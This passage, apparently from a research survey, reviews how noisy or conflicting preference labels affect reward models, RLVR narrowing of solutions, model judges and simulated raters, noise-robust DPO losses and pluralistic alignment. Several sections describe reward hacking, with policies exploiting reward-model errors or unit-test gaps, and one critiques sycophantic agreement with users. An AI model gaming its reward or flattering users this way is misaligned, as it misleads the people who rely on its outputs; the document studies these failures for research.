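Random errors in preference labels may do more harm than random errors by an automatic grader. A grader that errs at random does so independently on each attempt, so its errors cancel over many attempts. A flipped preference label enters the dataset once, before the policy starts training. The reward model that learns from it then gives the same answer the same score every time, even when the score is wrong, and the policy can exploit that mistake repeatedly. Random error among raters can therefore become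 consistent error in the reward. This may be why flipping a quarter of the labels visibly worsened overoptimization in the simulations of human feedback, while much larger random errors only slowed Egashira and colleagues' models.

A gap in a test suite comes from what its writers forgot to test and does not change during training, while a learned reward model's errors depend on its data and tend to grow as the policy's answers become less like that data. Hacking of unit tests shows that reward hacking does not require rater disagreement, but it cannot show whether a simulated panel of raters is realistic or what flip rate the panel should have.

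### One attempt against many

Evidence that RLVR narrows a model's solutions comes mostly from a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and a harder one on 2%. Its average success rate across the two is 16% with one attempt per problem and over 99% with 256. If training raises the 30% to 90% and lowers the 2% to zero, the averages become 45% and 50%. The model is now more reliable on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve the harder problem.

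Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's did not close the gap.

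With that many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reproduces the base model's lead at large k, but then counts an attempt only if a language model also judges the reasoning correct. The trained model still scores well by that stricter measure. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand, using the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. So luck doesn't explain the base model's successes there, but the samples are small and the problems are easy by current standards.

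Training without automatic rewards can cause similar narrowing. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports it after supervised fine-tuning, even when the dataset as a whole contained varied styles of reasoning. Showing the model several styles for the same problem largely prevented it.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss of coverage to problems that the base model rarely solves. A small group of attempts at such a problem may contain no right answer, so training has nothing to reinforce. Zhou kept the model close to its starting point on those problems and trained normally on the rest, which improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage compared with standard training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) instead treats lost coverage as a tradeoff for higher accuracy. Both may be right, because Zhou's method could preserve more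 coverage than standard training does and still lose some relative to the base model.

Egashira and colleagues measured coverage (pass@16) with both accurate and noisy graders. With an accurate grader, Qwen's pass@16 ended at 91.0%, below the 93.8% that the base model reached at a lower temperature. OLMo's rose from 81.0% to 96.2%, so training does not always reduce coverage. Random grading errors lowered final pass@16 by 0.6 to 1.8 points for Qwen and 2.6 to 9.2 points for OLMo, compared with the accurate grader.

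Pass@k is indirect evidence of mode collapse because it counts the problems a model can solve, and a model could score perfectly while solving each problem in only one way. The models that Karouzos and colleagues examined after direct training against graders had kept most of their diversity, as measured by the meaning of their outputs.

### Two equally rewarded answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing average reward is enough to produce collapse, even if the grader is perfect and several answers are equally good. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per answer, whose probabilities come from those scores in the usual way. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under idealized training, each score rises at a rate equal to

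probability of the answer × advantage of the answer

The log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities then changes at the difference between their rates.

Suppose answers A and B both earn 1 and a wrong answer C earns 0. The policy starts by giving A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%, for an average reward of 0.5. A and B have the same advantage, 0.5, but A's score rises at 0.15 and B's at only 0.10, because the policy already gives A more often. As A becomes more common relative to B, its score rises even faster relative to B's. Solving the equations shows that the policy goes from giving A 1.5 times as often as B at the start to 4.8 times as often when C has fallen to 1%, and about 13 times as often when C has fallen to 0.1%.

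This process happens only if the policy sometimes gives the wrong answer, C. If it gave only A and B, its average reward would be 1, both advantages would be zero, and the split would not change. Learning slows as C becomes rarer, so a real training run could stop well short of complete collapse. A language model's answers also share parameters, unlike those of the idealized policy.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies which policies are optimal rather than how training reaches them. Always giving A, always giving B and any mixture of the two all earn the maximum reward, so the objective doesn't favor variety. With a KL penalty added, the best policy keeps A and B at their starting ratio of three to two, however small the penalty, because both earn the same reward.

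Dymetman warns that this protection can fail when the model cannot represent the best policy exactly. In one of the paper's examples, three of five possible answers are right. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the starting model's proportions among the right answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases. With a KL coefficient below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because five points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for losing variety. A small penalty did not help in Yue and colleagues' experiments either, where a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

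Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the answer's share of the current group of attempts. If A and B earn the same reward, the more common one then becomes less common until they are equally frequent. On a grid with four equally rewarded regions, standard training settled on one region despite a bonus for randomness, while the corrected version found all four. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to match the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. On a benchmark of formal proofs, this gave better coverage than any earlier method they compared it with. Both remedies restored variety without making the grader's verdicts any less consistent.

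## How much human disagreement model judges and simulated rater pools reproduce

A model that stands in for human raters should give the verdicts people would give, including the conflicting ones. Researchers usually evaluate such judges by how often they match people's majority label. That rate is weak evidence of whether a judge's labels vary as people's do, and a judge can raise it by varying its labels less.

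### Matching the majority and matching the split

Suppose 60% of people prefer a long answer about sleep and 40% prefer a short one. A judge that always picks the long answer agrees with 60% of people but reproduces none of their disagreement. Two people drawn at random agree only 52% of the time, so the judge looks better than a person when measured by agreement. A judge that picks the long answer with 60% probability reproduces the split but also agrees with a random person only 52% of the time, so choosing between the two judges by their agreement with people would favor the one that never varies.

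Confidence scores can mislead in the same way. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, point out that a model with 100% confidence in the majority label has no calibration error if that label counts as correct, even when 40% of annotators disagree. The same score, used to predict what annotators will say, leaves out that 40%.

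They therefore use two other measures. If a share p of people give an item a particular label, the variance of the labels is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0 when everyone agrees. The first measure, the correlation between predicted and actual variance, shows how well a model predicts which items divide people. It ignores direction, so predicting 20% where the true share is 80% does not lower the correlation. The second measure, the average gap between predicted and actual shares, does include that error.

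### Forecasting which items divide people

Ni and colleagues tested models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on five sets of human labels: one on hate speech, three on emotions, and the preferences in HelpSteer2. For models that answered without reasoning first, the correlation between predicted and actual variance averaged 0.36 on hate speech but 0.14 on preferences. The best result on preferences was 0.23. Some of the shortfall comes from the human labels, because chance strongly affects the observed split when only four or five people rate each item.

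The models predicted disagreement much better when asked for a percentage than when the researchers sampled ten labels and counted them. On the items that divided people most, the stated percentages were closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons. Sampling predicted the majority label better, as expected, because its prompt asked for the most likely human label. A simulation that collects labels one at a time may therefore repeatedly get the majority's label from a model that could have estimated the split if asked for it.

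Asking for percentages doesn't solve the problem, though. On the most divisive items, where the minority made up at least a third of the raters, the models' stated percentages were off by an average of 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and the prompt. Answering "half" every time would have been off by at most 17 points on these items. A constant answer would do badly on items where people agree, but the comparison shows that the models often gave lopsided forecasts for nearly even splits.

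Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on thousands of human labels. Their predicted splits on divisive HelpSteer2 pairs were off by only 9 and 11 points, but their variance correlations on random pairs were 0.00 and 0.02. They probably did well on the divisive pairs by predicting a nearly even split for every pair. Human labels helped more clearly on hate speech, where one of the small models reached a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best language model.

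Training against automatic graders seems to make models worse at predicting human disagreement. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models trained this way with chat models built on the same base models, and the reasoning models won only 18% of 50 comparisons on divisive items. Reasoning itself probably wasn't the cause, because asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their forecasts in 70% of comparisons. In a sample of 40 items, the reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered people with different backgrounds.

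Emotion labels allow a similar test with more categories. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each and compared these labels with those from three to five people per comment. They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The models' average divergence from people was between 0.45 and 0.59. A smaller model fine-tuned on human labels from the same dataset scored 0.30.

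For comparison, if three raters name three different emotions, a fourth person who repeats one of their labels has a divergence of 0.46 from the group, about the same as the best of the four models. No two raters shared a label for a quarter of the sampled comments, so some large divergences were unavoidable.

The correlation between the spread of human labels and the spread of model labels is stronger evidence. It was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models, but 0.47 for the fine-tuned model, which was compared with the same noisy human labels. The models matched people best on emotions that have obvious keywords, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval.

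### Consistent judges and shared errors

A model judge can give consistent scores that match human ratings poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 responses three times each from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score, and they overrated the responses by about 23 and 10 points, respectively.

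The nine human raters in this experiment barely disagreed. The average correlation between any two of them was 0.97, which is remarkably high for judgments of open-ended text. This rules out human disagreement as an explanation for the model judges' poor scores, but it also means the experiment doesn't test how such judges behave when people disagree. Both judges are small and old by current standards.

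Newer judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another and still make many of the same mistakes as each other. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of riddles from 62 communities, used Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to grade models' answers. Two native speakers agreed on whether answers were correct with a kappa of 0.80, and each judge agreed with them at 0.79 to 0.81. The two judges shared about two thirds of their errors.

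Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of answers. If they share two thirds of their errors, both will be wrong on nearly 7%, and a vote between them cannot correct those errors.

Some of the shared errors followed a pattern. Both judges accepted 9% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that native speakers had rejected, and 7% of the rejected answers from GPT-5.5. They were also too strict with valid answers that differed from the reference answer. Each judge rejected 25 to 29% of these, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. Training against such a judge would discourage correct but unusual answers, even if its verdicts were consistent.

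When the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two native speakers also disagreed 27% of the time, more than eight times as often as when the judges agreed. Disagreement between judges can therefore help researchers find difficult cases, but agreement is weaker evidence that a case is easy.

### Evidence that people and models find the same texts difficult

The best evidence for model raters comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published studies. They labeled 100 texts per study themselves, without discussing them, and gave 13 language models the same written instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees.

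In the seven studies where the three coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the coders' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that had divided the coders. In the studies with higher agreement, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5% of the time when the coders were unanimous and 25% of the time when the coders were split. The increase was nearly the same in the other studies.

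These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models disagree for reasons unrelated to human disagreement. They are also more encouraging than the weak correlations in the audits of preferences and emotions. One reason may be that some of the disagreement here came from ambiguity, which a model can detect by reading the text or instructions. It can't learn a rater's taste that way. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the unclear instructions for one study, the coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed with the coders more. The coders were also three doctoral students at the same university, who may differ less in their values than the public does.

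The models' disagreement was on the right texts, but probably too small. Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with one coder at a time and called a text ambiguous if the other two coders disagreed. Because there were only two possible labels, the coder being compared was always in the majority on ambiguous texts. The models matched that coder about 66% of the time, so they chose the majority's label about as often as the coders did, who had split two to one.

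If each of the 13 models had made that choice independently, two labels drawn at random from theirs would have differed about 41% of the time on these texts. The actual rate was 25%, because the models often gave the same label, sometimes the lone dissenter's. A pool of models may therefore be better at identifying ambiguous items than at estimating how people will split on them.

### Ways to make simulated raters differ

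Experimenters can add disagreement to a simulation in several ways. The table shows which kind of human disagreement each method comes closest to imitating.

| Method | What it can imitate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Uncertainty about near ties | Lasting tastes |
| Several models or prompts | Different readings of an unclear request | Views that no model in the pool expresses |
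| Random flips | Slips | Which pairs people find difficult |
| The error types in B-Pref | Slips, near ties and lapses of attention | Differences in values |
| Personas | Lasting differences between types of people | Most differences between individuals |
| Models fitted to individual raters | An individual's lasting tastes | People with too few labels |

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more random, but does little to concentrate the extra variation where people disagree. When Inoshita and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's divergence from people fell only from 0.575 to 0.554, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.547 to 0.454. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was about 0.21 for all four models at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5.4-mini's was slightly higher at a temperature of 0. Inoshita and colleagues caution that sampling from one model is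 conceptually different from asking several people.

Disagreement among different models tracks ambiguity better, as the political texts showed. However, the models may differ in ability rather than in outlook, as AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated raters probably did. The shared errors in *CulturalRiddles* also suggest that adding models can add many more votes than independent opinions. Varying the prompt takes fewer resources than adding models, and Nakamura and colleagues found that for most models, small prompt changes altered more labels on texts that had divided the coders than on other texts.

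Random flips are the simplest option and can match any overall rate of disagreement, but they ignore how close a pair is. B-Pref, the benchmark with simulated robots, adds more realistic mistakes. Lee and colleagues begin with a deterministic judge, which they call a teacher, and change its behavior in five ways:

- A stochastic teacher draws each label from the Bradley-Terry model.
- A mistaken teacher gives the wrong label 10% of the time.
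- A skipping teacher declines to judge if neither clip contains enough of the desired behavior.
- A teacher who allows ties marks two clips as equal if their rewards differ by less than a threshold.
- A myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, so in a clip of 25 steps the first counts only 8% as much as the last.

Lee and colleagues tested these changes one at a time with two learning algorithms. Both algorithms often did poorly with stochastic and mistaken teachers. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, labels from teachers who skipped pairs or marked ties were more useful than perfect labels. Human-like rating does not always make training harder, because declining to choose between similar clips can be better than forcing a choice.

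The benchmark's realism is limited. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each change on its own may not exactly model a real person, and they chose settings such as the 10% error rate without fitting them to human labels. All five teachers also use the same true reward, so a population of them would disagree about which clip is better but agree on what the robot should do.

Personas are meant to supply those deeper differences. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with the same user over several sessions, gives each simulated user a random persona from a large collection and three random preferences about how the assistant should behave. One user may want concise answers with the main points at the end, while another expects detailed steps. The preferences come from research in psychology and human-computer interaction, so each one is plausible. Random assignment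 produces variety but does not reproduce how common each preference is among real people or which ones tend to occur together.

Demographics and psychological traits together explained only a small share of the variation in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings. Xu and Jurgens cite similar evidence that adding demographics to models of raters may bring only limited gains. They also cite research in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. A persona that describes a rater's values may therefore be more useful than one that lists an age and a country, but it could still miss most differences between individuals.

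Models fitted to individual raters learn these differences from the raters' labels. Xu and Jurgens describe three families of such models. The oldest assumes that every item has one hidden true label and estimates how often each rater departs from it, so it treats a rater's lasting tastes as errors. Another gives each rater a separate output layer on top of a shared network. The most recent represents each rater by a list of numbers learned from that rater's labels, which lets a single model cover thousands of people who have each labeled only a few items.

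These models are easier to validate than personas, because researchers can hide some of a person's labels and test whether the model predicts them. They need enough labels per person to learn from, and the gains from personalization can be small, as they were in PRISM-X. Researchers can reduce the need for data by assuming that raters' characteristics come from a shared distribution, which keeps the estimates for people with few labels close to the average. A simulator built this way should draw labels from the predicted probabilities, because always using a person's most likely label would remove that person's slips and uncertainty about near ties.

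### Simulated users who want different things

Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, combine lasting preferences with the B-Pref mistakes. They simulated populations of 12 and 100 users who wanted a robot to move at different speeds. In some runs, users also cared about its energy use or height. Each user's true satisfaction score was 1 when the robot behaved exactly as that user wanted and fell towards 0 as its behaviour moved away from that target. Kim and Choi trained a reward model for every user, first on perfect labels and then on labels with all five B-Pref changes applied at once.

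Labeling mistakes had no consistent effect on user satisfaction. When Kim and Choi trained a separate policy for each of 12 users in the usual way, the mistakes lowered average satisfaction from 0.34 to 0.31 on one speed task and raised it from 0.25 to 0.31 on another. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are harmless, because they trained every reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of the perfect labels, which excluded the poor reward models that the mistakes might otherwise have produced.

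Differences between users mattered more. With perfect labels, satisfaction on the first task averaged 0.34 across the 12 users but was only 0.02 for the worst-served user. For a user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even when training lasted eight times as long. The reward model was accurate, but a policy starting from random movements did not learn to reach that speed.

Kim and Choi therefore started some users' training from policies already trained for others, so that learning a high speed could start from a policy for a moderate one. This raised the worst-served user's satisfaction to 0.35 and the average to 0.51. The result supports the claim that simulations need different users to show which users a failure hurts. A simulation with a single user who wanted a moderate speed would not have revealed the problem, no matter how many of that user's labels it flipped.

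Each user had their own reward model, so the result does not show what happens when training pools conflicting preferences into one. The users were also simple programs. In the tasks with two preferences, Kim and Choi left out combinations that were hard for the robot to achieve, such as high speed with low energy use, although real people may well want them.

### Checks beyond average agreement

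*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal test that can help decide whether a model may replace a human rater. The test calculates Krippendorff's alpha from three human labels per item, then recalculates it after replacing one label per item with the model's. Repeating this with many random samples of items and labels shows how uncertain the change in alpha is. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% significance level, a loss of agreement greater than a set margin.

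The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement, which is measured as 1 − alpha. Human alpha in MultiPref is 0.28, so the mixed panel's alpha could fall to about 0.21 and stay within the margin. The test usually needs only about 100 items, and it works even when different people labeled different items.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Letting each model use its best prompt raised this to 95, but also gave each model several chances to pass. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

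Passing can be misleading when the goal is to simulate disagreement. In 49 of the 71 passing cases, adding the model increased agreement. The judge that always picks the long answer about sleep also increases agreement. On items that split people 60 to 40, two members of an all-human panel disagree 48% of the time. Replacing one of three people with this judge lowers the average disagreement between pairs to 42.7%, so the judge passes easily even though it never picks the minority's answer.

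Omar and colleagues propose an equivalence version of the test for studies of disagreement. A model also fails this version if it raises agreement by more than the margin. The judge in the example reduces disagreement by 11%, so it would narrowly fail with enough items. On items split 70 to 30, it would reduce disagreement by 19% and clearly fail.

Each demographic group needs a separate test. On the DICES safety conversations, four models passed when the human labels came from everyone, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters, who by one measure agreed with each other more than raters in other racial and ethnic groups did. Greater agreement makes the margin smaller, so the three failures may reflect a stricter test as well as a mismatch in views.

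The test is also unreliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that labeled at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that level. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with people. It uses only one model label per item, so it doesn't compare the model's distribution of labels with the human one.

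Researchers who have many human labels per item can check the distribution directly. They can randomly divide the raters into two panels and measure how much the panels' label distributions differ on each item. A simulated panel of the same size should differ from either human panel about as much as the human panels differ from each other. The emotion study lacked this human baseline. On items with known answers, a similar comparison can show whether simulated raters share more of their errors than people do.

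Neither comparison can show whether simulated raters have stable preferences. A judge that picked every label at random with 60-40 odds would match the human split and pass the equivalence test, even if every real rater had a stable preference. Asking the judge about the same pair twice would reveal the difference.

Repeating questions doesn't show whether a rater's taste carries over to new pairs. To test this, researchers could fit one model to everyone's pooled labels and another to individual raters, then compare their predictions on pairs that neither has seen. If the individual model's advantage is much larger for simulated raters than for real ones with the same number of labels, the simulated tastes are too strong or too simple. If the individual model has an advantage for real raters but not for simulated ones, the simulator has added random noise instead of individual preferences.

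## Methods that filter disagreement out and methods that keep it

When labels conflict, a developer can treat the conflict as error and try to remove it, or as information about people and try to keep it. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer the long answer about sleep (B) and three prefer the short one (A). The developer could treat the three labels for A as mistakes and try to recover a unanimous preference for B, or treat them as tastes and try to give those three people, or people like them, what they want.

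### Correcting for random flips

Two well-known corrections change the loss in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Write L(w, l) for the ordinary loss when the dataset records w as the winner and l as the loser. It equals −log p, where p is the preference probability implied by how far training has raised each response's probability above the starting model's. With an assumed flip rate e, the corrected losses are

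conservative loss = (1 − e) L(w, l) + e L(l, w)

robust loss = ((1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)) / (1 − 2e)

Mitchell proposed the conservative version in 2023, and Chowdhury and colleagues proposed the robust one. To compare them, suppose B is the better answer, labels flip 30% of the time, and the policy gives "B beats A" a probability of 80%. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for a correct label and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for a flipped one.

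| Loss (e = 0.3) | If the label is B | If the label is A | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Conservative | 0.64 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Robust | −0.82 | 2.65 | 0.22 |

The robust loss averages 0.22, the same as the loss with the correct label. In the average, the two L(A, B) terms have weights e(1 − e) and −e(1 − e), so they cancel. L(B, A) has weight (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves L(B, A) alone. This holds for any policy and any flip rate below one half, which is why statisticians call the loss unbiased.

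With many labels on this pair, the ordinary loss would lead the policy to a 70% preference for B, the conservative loss to 58%, and the robust loss to 100%. The conservative loss therefore ends up further from the truth than the ordinary loss, which makes no correction. Its advantage is that one wrong label can't produce an extreme preference, because the loss rises once the policy gives a recorded label a probability above 70%.

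The robust loss has the opposite weakness. Its two possible values are 2.5 times as far apart as the ordinary loss's, so it needs more labels to average out the errors. On a pair with a single label, it also falls without limit as the policy grows more certain of that label, even if the label is wrong.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on movie-review sentiment and on Anthropic's preference data. Ordinary DPO did much worse at high flip rates, while the robust loss was affected less than either alternative. In practice, they tune the assumed flip rate by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data.

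### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of raters who preferred a response. If a share s preferred B, the loss is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

where p is now the model's probability that B wins. This has the same form as the conservative loss, except that s comes from the raters of each pair instead of a single assumed flip rate. For the sleep pair, s is 0.7, and the fit is the same as training on all ten labels separately.

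Some developers instead derive soft labels from how strongly one rater prefers a response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that assigns the preferred response a probability of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65 for the four ratings from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". These probabilities imply reward gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such values are arbitrary and not based on a model of how people choose ratings. Their method learns how large the reward gap must be for people to move from one rating to the next. It predicted held-out ratings to within one level about 85% of the time.

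A soft label of 0.65 can mean that 65% of people prefer B or that one person only slightly prefers it. Always giving B disappoints about a third of users in the first case but nobody in the second.

Soft labels may also affect reward hacking. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on soft labels and another on majority labels, both from MultiPref, the dataset with four raters per pair. They used each model to train a small policy and measured the policy's gold reward with a separate 13-billion-parameter model. The two reward models did about equally well under best-of-n sampling. But under reinforcement learning, the gold reward of the policy trained with the majority-label model soon began to fall, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

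Removing real disagreement seems to have made overoptimization worse here, whereas in AlpacaFarm adding random flips made it worse. Both could be true, because random flips add errors, while a majority vote discards information about which pairs are close. Majority labels also produced larger reward gaps, so the same KL penalty would have restrained the policy less, and this could account for much of the difference.

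### Tests with flipped labels

Ordinary training sometimes works well on noisy labels without any correction. Im and Li flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in datasets of statements that express or reject a particular tendency, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related losses. Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart. It fell at lower flip rates for "desire to remove safety precautions" (distance 5.1) than for "willingness to make acausal trades" (distance 18.3).

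An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the statements more widely and was more robust, while a three-billion-parameter model was less robust. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before deciding whether to use a noise-resistant method, but they did not test such methods. They also chose statements with clear labels, so their results provide little evidence about pairs on which reasonable people differ.

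A different approach limits which features of a response the reward model can use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from many hidden features, whose values and weights can't be negative. Its statistical assumptions push most of these values and weights towards zero. This is meant to leave a few features to explain each judgment and to remove superficial ones, such as length.

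They trained two-billion-parameter reward models on 40,000 comparisons and flipped 10 to 40% of the labels. With 40% flipped, their method improved on the Bradley-Terry model by up to 16.7% and did about as well as a Bradley-Terry model did with 10 to 20% flipped. In best-of-n sampling, the gold reward for the Bradley-Terry model fell as the KL divergence grew, while the gold reward for their method kept rising with the proxy reward.

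The method did better even without added flips, so resistance to noise is only part of the explanation. On a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless responses, it scored 83.6% against 70.3% for the Bradley-Terry model. It also relied less on length. On a test set where the worse responses were deliberately longer, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. That is an improvement if length misleads raters, but some people who disagree about length actually want more detail.

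Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train two policies and report average improvements of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models on eight benchmarks. However, averaging the individual benchmark scores gives improvements of only 7.5 and 0.2 points.

The same experiments included label smoothing, which applies the conservative loss to a reward model. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, smoothing lowered one model's accuracy from 64.5% to 61.1% with 40,000 comparisons but raised it from 68.2% to 70.6% with 400,000. These runs used the original labels, whose error rate is unknown, so the results can't show whether smoothing failed to remove errors or removed something useful.

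### Errors that depend on the item

Real mistakes are more common on some pairs than on others, so a single flip rate corrects easy pairs too much and hard pairs too little. Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method that matches the items in two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. They match the labeled responses with the reward model's predictions for the same responses. Two matched items differ little if their responses have similar meanings and the label is close to the prediction.

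Ordinary optimal transport must match every label, including wrong ones. Pan and colleagues let the method leave a fixed share of labels unmatched, and those labels have no effect on that training step. If most labels on concise health advice are low and one is high, the high label matches poorly, and the method will probably leave it unmatched. The best share to keep was roughly one minus the flip rate, so with 30% of labels flipped, the developer would keep about 70%.

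Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured how closely each method predicted the original labels on unmodified test data. The table shows the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

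Earlier methods already achieved most of the improvement over ordinary training. When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.745 for safety on one benchmark, compared with 0.727 under ordinary reward training, and 0.268 on another, compared with 0.217. They acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels are more consistent across similar responses than wrong ones. That assumption fails when a rater has a minority taste, such as liking short answers, because that rater's labels also conflict with most labels on similar responses.

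Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each pair while training the policy. If the policy gives a recorded label probability p and the estimated flip probability is ε, the loss is

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

As ε approaches one half, the label has less influence. Above one half, training pushes the policy towards the opposite label. By contrast, the conservative and robust losses apply the same correction to every pair.

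The flip probability depends on the responses' average length and the difference in their lengths, on how predictable they are to the policy, and on the policy's implicit rewards. Xu and colleagues include length because longer responses are harder to read and may cause more mistakes. But length was the most common reason for disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, and many of those disagreements probably reflected taste. A method that learns to assign a higher flip probability to pairs that differ in length could discount those differences in taste.

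Xu and colleagues prove that training with their loss leads to the same policy as training on clean labels, but the proof requires accurate flip probabilities. The split between raters on a single pair isn't enough to determine how much of their disagreement is error.

### Three senses of pluralistic alignment

Methods that keep disagreement need a different goal from recovering one correct label. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three, which apply to the question about sleep as follows:

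- An *Overton* pluralistic model covers the range of reasonable answers, for example by giving both a quick tip and a detailed plan. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
- A *steerable* model can adopt a particular set of preferences, so a user who wants short answers can get them.
- A *distributional* model gives different answers in the same proportions as a population would. If 70% of people favor the long answer, it gives that answer 70% of the time.

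A model can meet one goal and fail another. If it always presents both options, it covers the range but annoys users who wanted one sentence. If it chooses at random to match the population's proportions, it often gives individual users the wrong kind of answer.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that all three goals overlook what happens within a conversation. A model that agrees with every user would look pluralistic on average, because its answers would vary as much as its users' opinions, yet no user would encounter a view different from their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to point out that a question is contested and to change position only for a reason, not because a user insists.

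Their objection matters most for steerable models. Learning that someone likes short answers is useful, but the same mechanism could learn that they like being told they are right. A method that preserves each rater's preferences will preserve both unless the developer decides which ones the model should follow.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, so it can represent a response that some people love and others dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed such models to reveal the hidden context behind conflicting labels. They also used the models to rank responses more cautiously, by a low point in the predicted range instead of the average, which made the models less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around safety training.

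Fang and colleagues study the most common version, which gives each response a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer B to A is then

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((r_B − r_A) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a close vote only by shrinking the gap between scores. This model can also do it by widening the spread.

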